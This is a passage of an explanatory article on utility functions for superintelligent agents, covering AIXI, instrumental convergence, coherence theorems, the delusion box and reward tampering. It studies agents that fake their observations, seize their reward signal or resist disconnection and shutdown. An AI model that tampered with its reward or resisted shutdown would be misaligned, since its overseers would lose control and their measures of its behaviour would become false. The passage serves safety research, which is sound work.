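# Utility-function designs for safe superintelligent agents and their critiques

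## How a history, a world model and a utility function together choose an action

A utility function is a rule that gives a number to each way events might turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe choice under uncertainty, and AI researchers use them to specify what a machine should achieve. An agent here is any system that acts on its surroundings and receives observations from them. A utility-maximising agent takes the action with the highest average score. Utility-function designs for safe superintelligent agents are proposals for this rule when the agent predicts and plans so much better than people that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an instruction.

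Marcus Hutter gave this picture its best-known mathematical form in 2000 with an ideal agent named AIXI. In 2011, Mark Ring, Laurent Orseau and Daniel Dewey used the same mathematics to argue that agents with reasonable-looking utility functions would do things their designers never intended, such as tampering with their own observations. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposed a remedy, and other researchers have since proposed utility functions that an agent learns from people, that permit shutdown, or that limit side effects. One objection to all of these proposals is that the agent can be no safer than its designers' description of what is valuable.

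### The equations

The central quantity is expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the example of a robot police officer that sees a hitman aiming at a victim. The hitman and the victim may each end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine possible outcomes. Hibbard assigns each outcome a utility from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the victim's fate. If the robot shoots, the most likely outcome is a dead hitman and an unhurt victim. This outcome has probability 0.7 and utility 0.8, so it contributes 0.56 to the expected utility of shooting, and the other eight outcomes bring the total to 0.764. Holding fire has an expected utility of only 0.36, because the victim would probably die, so the robot shoots. With different utilities, the same probabilities could have led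 it to hold fire.

An agent that acts repeatedly needs more than this, since each action affects what later actions can achieve. Hibbard divides time into steps. At step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ from a finite set $A$ and receives an observation $o_t$ from a finite set $O$. The interaction history $h = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$ is the record of all actions and observations so far, and $|h|$ is its length in steps. The notation $ha$ means $h$ followed by action $a$, and $hao$ means $ha$ followed by observation $o$.

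The agent also needs a world model, a utility function and a discount. The world model $\rho$ (rho) assigns probabilities to histories, which determine $\rho(o \mid ha)$, the probability of seeing $o$ next if the agent does $a$ after $h$. For a self-driving car, this might be the probability of seeing a certain diner on the right after driving down a certain street. The utility function $u$ gives every history a number between 0 and 1. The discount $w(n)$ sets the weight of utility $n$ steps ahead. A common choice is $w(n) = \gamma^n$ with $\gamma$ (gamma) between 0 and 1; if $\gamma$ is 0.9, utility ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35. The weights must have a finite sum, because otherwise the total utility over an endless future could be infinite.

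The value of a history, judged from time $t$, is then

$$v_t(h) = u(h)\,w(|h| - t) + \max_{a \in A} v_t(ha)$$

In words: take the utility of the history $h$, scale it down according to how far ahead of $t$ it lies, and add the value of the best action available next. The value of an action is

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o \in O} \rho(o \mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

In words: for every observation that could follow the action, take the value of the history that would result, multiply it by the probability the model gives that observation, and add up the products. Each equation calls on the other, one step further into the future each time. The agent's choice is

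$$a_{|h|+1} = \operatorname{argmax}_{a \in A}\, v_{|h|+1}(ha)$$

where "argmax" picks out the action with the highest value, and not the value itself.

Hibbard compares the procedure to a giant game of chess in which the agent and its environment take turns. The agent assumes that it will make its own best move each time and that the environment will move with the probabilities in the model. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations, ten steps give 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible histories.

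### A care agent with two actions

A made-up example shows what each part contributes. Suppose an agent looks after one patient, and its only observation is the reading on a health monitor, which is accurate unless someone alters it. The agent can treat the patient, who then recovers with probability 0.8. Or it can alter the monitor to always read "healthy", leaving the patient untreated and with a 0.3 probability of recovery. The agent makes only one decision, so discounting doesn't matter and it only has to average utility over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

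| Action | Expected utility if the monitor reading counts | Expected utility if the patient's health counts |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Alter the monitor (always works) | 1 | 0.3 |
| Alter the monitor (works half the time) | 0.65 | 0.3 |

If utility is 1 for a "healthy" reading and 0 otherwise, altering beats treating by 1 to 0.8 in expected utility. The agent's model correctly gives the patient poor odds, but those odds don't affect the score. The same problem arises whenever an agent maximises a signal that it can alter. If utility is instead 1 for a recovered patient and 0 otherwise, treating wins by 0.8 to 0.3. The agent can't observe the patient's health directly, so this utility function has to score what the model infers about it, which is roughly what Hibbard means by a model-based utility function.

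Suppose utility still depends on the monitor and only the world model changes, so that altering the monitor works half the time and leaves it truthful otherwise. Altering it then gives a 0.65 chance of a "healthy" reading, which is 0.5 from successful tampering plus 0.5 × 0.3 from an untreated patient who recovers anyway. Treatment gives a 0.8 chance, so the agent treats the patient.

This agent is not safe, because it treats the patient only as long as it is poor at tampering. If altering works with probability $p$, it yields $0.3 + 0.7p$, which exceeds 0.8 once $p$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At $p = 0.5$, an outside observer could not tell the two utility functions apart, because both lead to treatment.

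The model only makes predictions. The utility function supplies all of the agent's motivation, since nothing else in the equations ranks outcomes. The maximisation uses both, so a change to either can change the action.

### AIXI

Designers could write the care agent's model by hand. An agent meant for the whole world would have to learn its model, and AIXI is Hutter's answer to how an ideal agent would do so. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the environment: a program takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations. A program $q$ that is $|q|$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-|q|}$, so a 10-bit program begins with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. Programs whose output conflicts with the history drop out, and the survivors make the predictions in proportion to their weights. AIXI's utility function is a reward signal, a number that arrives as part of each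 observation. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-|q|}$$

This is Hibbard's scheme with the recursion written out. The last sum is the world model. It runs over all programs $q$ that, on a universal computer $U$, turn the agent's actions into exactly the given observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The expression in square brackets is the utility, the total reward from the present step $k$ to the end of the agent's life at step $m$. The "max" and "sum" signs alternate because the two value equations are applied in turn.

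*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no agent achieves higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simple environments weighted most. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Hibbard remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start out knowing nothing about roads, while an ordinary self-driving system starts out knowing a good deal.

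Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy (a rule for turning histories into actions) has this property, so it does not set AIXI apart. For any policy, however foolish, some computable environment pays full reward forever to an agent that follows it and nothing to an agent that departs from it, so no rival can do better there.

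Their other results bear more directly on safety. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so AIXI's starting weights depend on the choice of universal computer. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, where it changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but it can greatly affect how an agent acts. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights that favours the hypothesis that the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain routine, but that any departure brings zero reward forever. If this hypothesis holds about 91 per cent of the weight, departing from the routine can be worth at most about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent keeps to any routine worth more than 0.1. It never discovers its mistake, because the false hypothesis and the unbiased ones predict the same observations as long as the agent follows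 the routine.

This construction leaves the utility function unchanged. A care agent that values the patient's actual health would likewise withhold treatment if its model gave a high enough probability that treatment kills. A good utility function is therefore not enough for good behaviour, even in theory. Leike and Hutter call their bad priors unnatural, and extra exploration can reduce the priors' influence, though exploring everything has its own dangers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as the theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent, with the same warning about priors.

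No computer can run AIXI. To find every program that fits the history, the agent would have to know which programs will eventually produce their output and which will run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide this. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, which means that some program could give provisional answers and eventually settle on the right one, with no signal that it had done so. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the standard definition fails even this weaker test, partly because exact ties between actions are hard to detect and partly because the usual formula for value assumes that the agent survives forever. An agent does pass the test if it accepts a value within a small margin of the best and computes value step by step, as in Hibbard's equations.

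Cruder approximations run on ordinary computers, and one learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text can count as a limited approximation to the predictive half of AIXI, to which planning could be added, but they say a significant gap remains between the theory and current practice. They also point out that AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Recent work extends the theory to remove that restriction.

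### Instrumental actions

Some actions raise expected utility under almost any utility function. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, warned on these grounds that a system with harmless goals may still do harm. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose utility function rewards winning games of chess. The robot's model predicts that it will win no games after someone unplugs it. The utility function gives that future a very low score, so the robot favours actions that prevent it. More computing power would help the robot win, and so would money for chess tutors. Because the utility function does not penalise breaking into computers or robbing banks, the robot would treat both as acceptable ways to get these resources. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, complained that audiences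 fiercely resisted the argument even though a nine-year-old could follow it.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a numerical example of the same effect, though it uses the example for a different purpose. An agent can repeat either a safe action that gives a reward of 1 each time, or a risky action that gives 2 but each time has an even chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The weight given to rewards halves with every step. On the first step the two actions tie, because a half chance of 2 is worth the same as a certain 1. Over the whole future, the safe action is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3. The difference comes entirely from later rewards that the agent might not survive to collect. The agent therefore chooses the safe action, even though its utility function has no term for survival.

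Hibbard's equations cannot quite express this example. They rescale the model's probabilities so that some observation always follows, so in effect the agent never dies. Hibbard acknowledges this limitation, and also that the framework assumes the utility function never changes, the agent has enough computing power, and nothing in the environment can damage the agent or spy on it. Arguments about self-protection require a model in which the history can stop or the agent can lose its ability to act.

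The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the general claim as the instrumental convergence thesis. Survival, keeping one's present goals, better technology, more resources and certain other intermediate aims improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Even a modest goal may not limit an agent's use of resources. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips can always use more resources to check the count again, if it has nothing better to do and loses nothing by checking. Retellings often omit Bostrom's qualifications. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to expand, or whose rivals have already taken the available resources.

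In the examples, the argument is simple arithmetic. It is harder to make exact for "almost any goal", and Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the original arguments "primarily philosophical" and set out to give them a formal basis. Bostrom's companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In Hibbard's equations that is true by construction, because $\rho$ and $u$ are separate inputs, but we can't tell from the notation whether the systems people actually build divide so neatly.

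Omohundro, Bostrom and Hibbard also disagree about terms. Omohundro speaks of "drives", by which he means "tendencies which will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He points out that nobody has a "drive" to fill in a tax return, even though doing so helps with almost any plan in life. Hibbard rejects "instrumental goals" too. In the equations, the utility function is the only source of motivation, and spying, lying or resisting shutdown are simply actions, which the agent takes only if they raise expected utility. If these were separate drives, designers would have to find and block them one by one, and Hibbard thinks they are too many and too subtle for that. But if they are only actions, a utility function that gives high enough scores to histories without spying and lying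 would remove the agent's reason for them. Such a function exists in theory, but designers would still need to work out how to write it.

Good behaviour can also be instrumental. The care agent that values only the monitor reading treats the patient because treatment is the best available way to get a "healthy" reading while tampering works only half the time. Bostrom warns against relying on this kind of cooperation, because it lasts only as long as the circumstances that make it useful to the agent. The care agent would switch to tampering once the chance of success passed 5/7.

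## What a utility function over histories can express

The care agent made a single decision, so its utility function only had to score a single result. An agent that acts for years needs a utility function that scores whole histories. The most general kind doesn't restrict how those scores relate, so two histories that differ only in their third observation may get completely different scores.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by maximising rewards, usually uses a narrower kind of utility function. It scores a history by adding up the rewards from each step, and each reward depends only on the state of the environment at that step. An even narrower function would score only the state of the world at one moment, regardless of how that state came about.

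Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), gives an example that distinguishes these rules. An author wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. A snapshot of the world cannot establish whether the author has succeeded, because records of earlier readings may be missing or false. A sum of yearly rewards cannot represent the goal either. Suppose there are only two years, and "read, read" should score 1 and the other three histories 0. If each year contributes a separate score, "read, read" and "unread, unread" must together total the same as "read, unread" and "unread, read", because both pairs use each yearly score once. But the first pair should total 1 and the second 0. A utility function over histories can assign the four scores directly.

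The difference between utility functions and reward functions disappears if rewards may depend on the whole past, because the environment could then give a reward of 0 at every step before the last and 1 or 0 at the last. For this reason, Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* treats the two as interchangeable so long as both can depend on history, while noting that rewards typically depend only on states. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* shows that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function with that restriction.

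### From Hay's optimal agents to Dewey's

Dewey's 2011 proposal for a more general agent than AIXI owes much to Hay (2005), in *Optimal Agents*. Hay started from the idea that AI means making things that achieve what we want, and took "what we want" to be that some variable in the world, which he called the effect, has certain values. For an air conditioner, the effect is the temperature of the room over time. The agent may never observe the effect directly, so Hay scores a complete history by what it implies about the effect:

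$$u(h) = \sum_e U(e)\,P(e \mid h)$$

The formula multiplies the utility of each possible effect $e$ by the probability of that effect given the history, then adds up the products. One of Hay's examples is an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent sees and controls only part of the grid, but its utility is the number of gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid) on the whole grid, so it has to infer how many are outside its view.

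A reward-maximising agent is a special case in which the effect is the sequence of rewards and $U$ adds them up. The history already contains the rewards, so the agent doesn't have to infer them. Hay pointed out that this makes the reward case much easier. An agent can check a prediction about its next observation one step later and learn from its error, but it generally cannot check an inference about the effect.

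Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, applied this scheme to agents far more intelligent than people. His observation-utility maximiser keeps the structure of AIXI and makes one replacement in Hutter's formula:

$$[r_k + \cdots + r_m] \;\longrightarrow\; U(a_1 o_1 \ldots a_m o_m)$$

A utility function $U$ replaces the total reward and assigns a number to the complete history up to the final step $m$. Designers can now choose $U$ themselves. Dewey's main proposal, an agent that learns its utility function from experience, builds on this form.

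Hibbard objected to a draft that the new agent was still a reward maximiser, because one could set every reward to zero until the last step and make the last reward equal to $U$. Dewey answered that in AIXI rewards come from the environment as part of the observation, so a quantity that the designers define mathematically is not a reward in that sense. Both are right about the arithmetic, but the source of the number matters for safety. An agent can try to take control of a signal that reaches it from outside, but tampering can't change the number that a fixed formula gives to a particular history.

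The care agent can still try to bring about a history with misleading observations. *Universal agents and utility functions*, an online discussion of this replacement, includes the objection that a machine with only sensory data must find a way to tell real utility from apparent utility. Histories contain actions as well as observations, so designers could give a low score to every history in which the agent alters its monitor. But they would have to anticipate every other way of producing a false reading, and a capable agent would look for the ones they had missed.

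### Unlimited scores and histories that stop

Some utility functions over histories give the agent nothing it can maximise. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, Peter de Blanc (2009) considered an agent whose utility depends only on what it observes and which gives every computable environment a nonzero probability with a computable lower bound. If utility has no upper limit, and a program can find observations that guarantee a score above any given number, then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If a program can also find observations that guarantee a score below any given number, expected utility is always undefined, and the agent has no way to rank its options.

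The proof compares how fast utilities can grow with how fast probabilities shrink. In AIXI, a program 200 bits long starts with a weight of about 1 in 10^60, but it can specify an environment that later delivers a utility as large as 10^(10^100). As programs get longer, their weights shrink at a computable rate, while the largest number that a program of a given length can produce grows faster than any computable function. So there are infinitely many environments for which utility times probability is at least 1, and the expected utility sum does not converge. More experience doesn't solve the problem, because de Blanc constructs these environments to match everything the agent has seen so far.

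De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the theorem: let utility depend on something other than observations, use an uncomputable utility function, consider fewer environments, or put a bound on utility. The first avoids the theorem but does not guarantee that expected utility is finite. A bound on utility always does, and Hibbard's design has one because it scores utility from 0 to 1 and uses discount weights with a finite sum. But a bound restricts what designers can express. A utility function that gives the same credit for every additional life saved, however many there are, has no upper bound, so a bounded function must eventually give less credit for each additional life.

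Even a bounded utility function can leave the agent without a best policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can press a button once and receives a reward of $1 - 1/t$ if it does so at step $t$, with no discounting. It should press eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to the utility.

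The main difficulty in extending AIXI to general utility functions is that some of the programs it uses as hypotheses produce observations for a while and then run forever without producing another. No general procedure can filter these programs out in advance. Suppose that programs with nine-tenths of the weight predict a next observation and the rest predict nothing. Anyone extending AIXI then has to decide how to interpret the missing tenth.

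On the "death" reading, there is a 0.1 chance that the history ends here, so the utility function must also score histories that break off. The choice of zero point then affects which action the agent prefers. In the earlier example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2 but may end the history. Always choosing the safe action had a value of 1, and always choosing the risky one had a value of 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to -2 and -1/3, so the agent now prefers the risky action, because an early end spares it further negative rewards. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter on suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards.

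On the "ignorance" reading, the missing tenth is a gap in the agent's knowledge and implies nothing about death. Any way of distributing it over the possible continuations is admissible, so the agent has a whole set of probability distributions in place of one. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate actions with the Choquet integral, a kind of average for probabilities that don't add up to 1. For a utility function that is never negative, it is

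$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\,db$$

The calculation adds up, over all levels $b$, the probability that the model $\nu$ (nu) definitely assigns to a utility of at least $b$. Unassigned probability counts towards a level only if every possible continuation reaches that level. For bounded utilities, the result equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, so the agent in effect assumes the worst case.

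Assuming the worst can make this agent take more risks. In the original example every reward is either 1 or 2, so the worst outcome after the predictions stop is a reward of 1 at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter note that this raises the value of always taking the risk above 2/3. The extra rewards add 2/3, for a total of 4/3, so the risky policy now beats the safe one. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would add nothing, and both readings would give a value of 2/3.

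Two agents with the same rewards and the same hypotheses can choose opposite actions if their designers interpret silent programs differently. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that silence tends to coincide with death, and they admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. The Choquet version has a computational advantage. For suitable utility functions, a program can approximate its values from below, which is not always possible under the death interpretation.

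### The axioms, and the case against completeness

A common argument for studying utility maximisers is that any rational agent must be one. It rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, which assign probabilities to a set of outcomes, and imposed four conditions on its preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
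- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does after someone mixes the same third lottery into both in the same proportion.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, for some utility function over the outcomes. This function can be derived from the agent's choices. For example, full recovery might be the best outcome, with utility 1, and death the worst, with utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between a partial recovery and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of full recovery and a 0.3 chance of death, then partial recovery has utility 0.7. The theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes the agent ranks highly.

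The usual defence of the axioms is that violating them leaves an agent worse off. Ngo discusses a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up back where they started but $150 poorer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued from cases like this that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us, because a much smarter agent could spot any such mistake that we could.

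Completeness is the easiest axiom to doubt. Suppose the care agent has no preference between a painkiller for one patient and a longer life for another, and still has none when the painkiller is made slightly better. The agent lacks a ranking of the two options rather than being indifferent between them, because an indifferent agent would prefer the improved painkiller. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* allows for this by describing an agent's goals with a "possibly partial" utility function.

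A defender of the axiom can reply that gaps in the ranking also lead to losses. The agent might swap the better painkiller for the longer life, then the longer life for the ordinary painkiller, which it ranks below the one it started with. But it can avoid this loss by remembering what it gave up and refusing the second swap. *There are no coherence theorems* rejects the claim that agents which don't maximise expected utility must follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Some researchers hope to use incomplete preferences to make agents that don't resist shutdown.

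### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The agent that refuses the second swap makes its choice depend on the past. An observer could therefore still describe it as maximising a utility function over histories, but they could describe any behaviour that way.

In the draft that Hibbard criticised, Dewey remarked that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximiser. Take any policy $\pi$ and define

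$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows the policy $\pi$ gets utility 1 at every step. If it departs from $\pi$ once, it gets 0 from then on, so $\pi$ is optimal whatever the world model predicts.

Tim Tyler, a frequent participant in online debates about AI, welcomed the result as an answer to people who deny that humans have utility functions. An opponent compared the construction to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints the target around the holes. One must run the original agent to find out which action scores 1, and by then the action is known, so the score adds no information. Tyler replied that the construction only had to prove that a utility maximiser could behave in the same way. He was right about that, but his opponent was also right that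 nobody could use such a function to predict what the agent will do.

Shah used the same construction against Yudkowsky's argument. As Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises it, Shah's case is that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. Shah's example is a robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator. If it breaks down, in hindsight it was maximising a utility function that assigns the highest utility to breaking down at that moment. Shah adds that in a fully predictable world the axioms would require little more than transitivity, and that hardly anyone would conclude from transitivity alone that an AI system will be dangerous.

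Ngo examined whether a better definition of coherence could save the argument and found problems with two candidates. If preferences are over states, the traveller who goes in a circle is incoherent, but the author who wants a thousand years of readers cannot express that goal. If preferences are over whole histories, the author can express it, but the traveller also counts as coherent, since the traveller may just like going in circles. Even preferences over states rule out no behaviour if the agent may be indifferent between all states. Ngo later lost confidence in these two definitions, though not in the broad conclusion.

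Hibbard was right that some utility function gives an agent no reason to spy or lie, because every policy, including a safe one, maximises some utility function over histories. But to write that function down, designers would have to know the right action after every possible history, and if they knew that, they would have little need for the function. Because any policy can be represented this way, the fact that a system maximises expected utility does not imply that it will resist shutdown or that it will accept it.

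Fernandez grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that coherence arguments still imply pressure on agents. This is plausible for an agent that already has some goals, since it will achieve more of them if its actions stop undermining each other, but an agent that twitches at random is under no such pressure.

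Other defenders of Yudkowsky appeal to training. Developers score AI systems on results, and a system that goes round in circles and wastes resources scores lower, so training tends to remove the behaviour. This seems to me the best reply, but it relies on facts about how people build AI, which don't follow from the axioms.

Shah accepts it too. He expects people to build goal-directed systems, and objects only to inferring this from a theorem about rational choice.

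Training also suggests a way to make the original argument less empty, which is to count two histories as the same outcome if no training process would ever distinguish them. No one trains a robot to produce one particular random sequence of twitches, so all such sequences count as one outcome, and no utility function over these outcomes can assign the sequence that occurred a higher utility than the others. The definition now excludes some behavior, but only because it includes an assumption about what training processes reward.

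Formal work on instrumental actions needs assumptions of the same kind. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent will take extra resources if those resources allow it to reach a strictly higher utility, a condition the twitching robot does not meet. Alex Turner instead draws the reward of each state at random and shows that, for most draws, a farsighted agent steers towards situations from which it can reach more final states.

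In a small made-up case, the probability that an agent resists disconnection depends on whether utilities are drawn for final states or for sequences of actions. The agent first either lets its operator disconnect it from its machinery or prevents this, and then sends one of three signals. If it is still connected, each signal leads to a different final state. If it is disconnected, the signals have no effect and the world ends up in a fourth state. If the utilities of the four final states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so the agent prevents the disconnection with probability 3/4. If utilities are instead drawn this way for the six possible sequences of actions, the probability falls to 1/2, because three sequences begin with each first action.

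## Utility read from a reward signal

The simplest way to give an agent a utility function is to send it the utilities as numbers, one at a time, as with AIXI's reward signal. Designers send high rewards when things go well and low rewards when things go badly, so they don't have to write down what they value. The agent has to work out what brings high rewards.

Dewey objected in 2011 that this method can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. People can get such an agent to play chess by rewarding it for winning, but winning is only a means to the reward. If the agent finds another way to get the same reward, its utility function gives it no reason to prefer chess. A weak agent never finds one, so it keeps playing chess. Dewey expected agents far more intelligent than people to get around this arrangement, and so to pursue goals that conflict with those of their designers.

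### The delusion box

In the same year, Ring and Orseau formalized this worry in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, with equations that Hibbard later used. They mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns to drive in circles. An agent with more control over its surroundings could take a more drastic shortcut by altering its own observations. They call any mechanism that allows this a delusion box.

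The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. At step $t$ the inner environment puts out an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The function $d_t$ turns one observation into another, and the agent writes the program for it. Each action therefore has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action in the inner environment. At first the box passes observations through unchanged. A reward maximiser can reprogram it to set the reward to 1, the highest possible value, and leave the rest of the observation as it was.

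The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists. Let $P(DB)$ be the probability that its model gives to this, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects per step if it leaves the box alone. If it programs the box to pay 1, it gets 1 when the box exists and, at worst, 0 when it doesn't:

$$v(\text{use}) > P(DB) \cdot 1$$

If it leaves the box alone, it gets $\bar r$ when the box exists and, at best, 1 when it doesn't:

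$$v(\text{not use}) < P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB)) \cdot 1 = 1 - P(DB)(1 - \bar r)$$

The agent certainly prefers the box once the lower limit on using it exceeds the upper limit on not using it. Collecting the terms in $P(DB)$ gives

$$P(DB)\,(2 - \bar r) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that earns 0.5 per step by honest work will use the box by the time it thinks the box is more than 2/3 likely to exist. If it earns 0.8 per step, the threshold is 5/6. The agent may switch at a lower probability, because the derivation assumes the worst outcome from trying the box and the best outcome from leaving it alone. The care agent switched at 5/7, partly because a failed attempt at tampering could still leave it with a "healthy" reading.

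An agent that pursues a goal instead of reward can also prefer to fake its observations. Ring and Orseau consider an agent whose goal is defined by its observations and can be reached only once. Each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the agent could fake the required observations in 2 steps but would need 12 steps to bring them about in the inner environment. Faking is then better if $P(DB)$ exceeds $2^{2-12}$, or about one in a thousand. This threshold is much lower than the reward maximiser's because the value of success falls so quickly with delay.

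Another of their agents gets utility 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes fewer mistakes learning that the box exists than it would learning how a complicated inner environment works. Once it is confident about the box, it programs the box with a sequence it can predict perfectly and never has to deal with the inner environment again.

The exception is the knowledge seeker, whose utility is $u(h) = -\rho(h)$. It does best when its history is as improbable as possible under its starting beliefs, so in practice it looks for observations that rule out many hypotheses about the world. A box that shows the agent the output of its own program can't provide these, because the agent already knows what the program will produce. The box also blocks observations that could have told the agent more about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker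 may be the best basis for a general AI.

That recommendation is hard to accept as a safety proposal. The knowledge seeker keeps its attention on the real world, but its utility function contains nothing about what should happen there. If it were in charge of a patient, it would favour the treatment that taught it most, whether or not the patient recovered.

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. The algebra for the reward maximiser is sound, but it applies only once the agent thinks the box likely enough, and they assume the agent has explored enough to reach that point. With Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, an agent of this kind may never explore. The result about the knowledge seeker covers only a version that already knows the true environment, and it establishes only that this version will not use the box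 consistently. Ring and Orseau expect much the same behaviour from the version that has to learn the environment.

Ring and Orseau argue that a deluded agent that feeds itself high scores may not be harmless, because it could lose those scores if something altered its program. In their simple example, the environment can replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always sets the box to 0. The original agent gets reward 1 exactly as long as its own code survives, so a reward maximiser has the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is survival. The reward maximiser can also watch for threats, because it needs to falsify only the reward and can leave the rest of the observation intact. The goal seeker and the predictor have to replace what they see, which blinds them to danger.

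Hibbard proposed computing utility from a learned model of the world to address the problem of the delusion box. Researchers who kept the reward signal had to ask whether an agent would find such a shortcut even if no one gave it a box.

### Two hypotheses about where reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would interfere with how its reward is provided, even if the reward measured exactly what people want. In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using a magic box whose screen displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The number is always right. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

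The agent has to learn what its reward depends on. One hypothesis, which Cohen calls the distal model, is that reward equals the number on the screen. Another, the proximal model, is that reward equals the number the camera records. Both fit everything the agent has observed equally well, because nothing has ever come between the screen and the camera.

The agent can test the distal and proximal models by holding a sheet of paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera while the screen shows 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, because the wires carry only what the camera sees, so it discards the distal model. From then on it has no reason to care about the number on the screen or the state of the world that the number describes.

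Designers might try to prevent this by holding up the paper themselves during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen replies that the proximal model would still fit this training with a small amendment, that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Enough such amendments might make the model too complicated for the agent to consider, a possibility Cohen would like people to investigate.

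The argument depends on six premises:

1. A very advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 plays of each. It can't do well without working out early what each game rewards.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If two hypotheses are both plausible and a test is cheap, it runs the test. Cohen thinks ordinary progress will lead to such agents, but has designed one that breaks this premise.
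3. The agent doesn't start with an enormous bias towards the distal model. A chess program probably does, because "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that someone could tamper with.
4. Experiments are cheap. They are not cheap for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because a test then uses up much of the time that matters to it.
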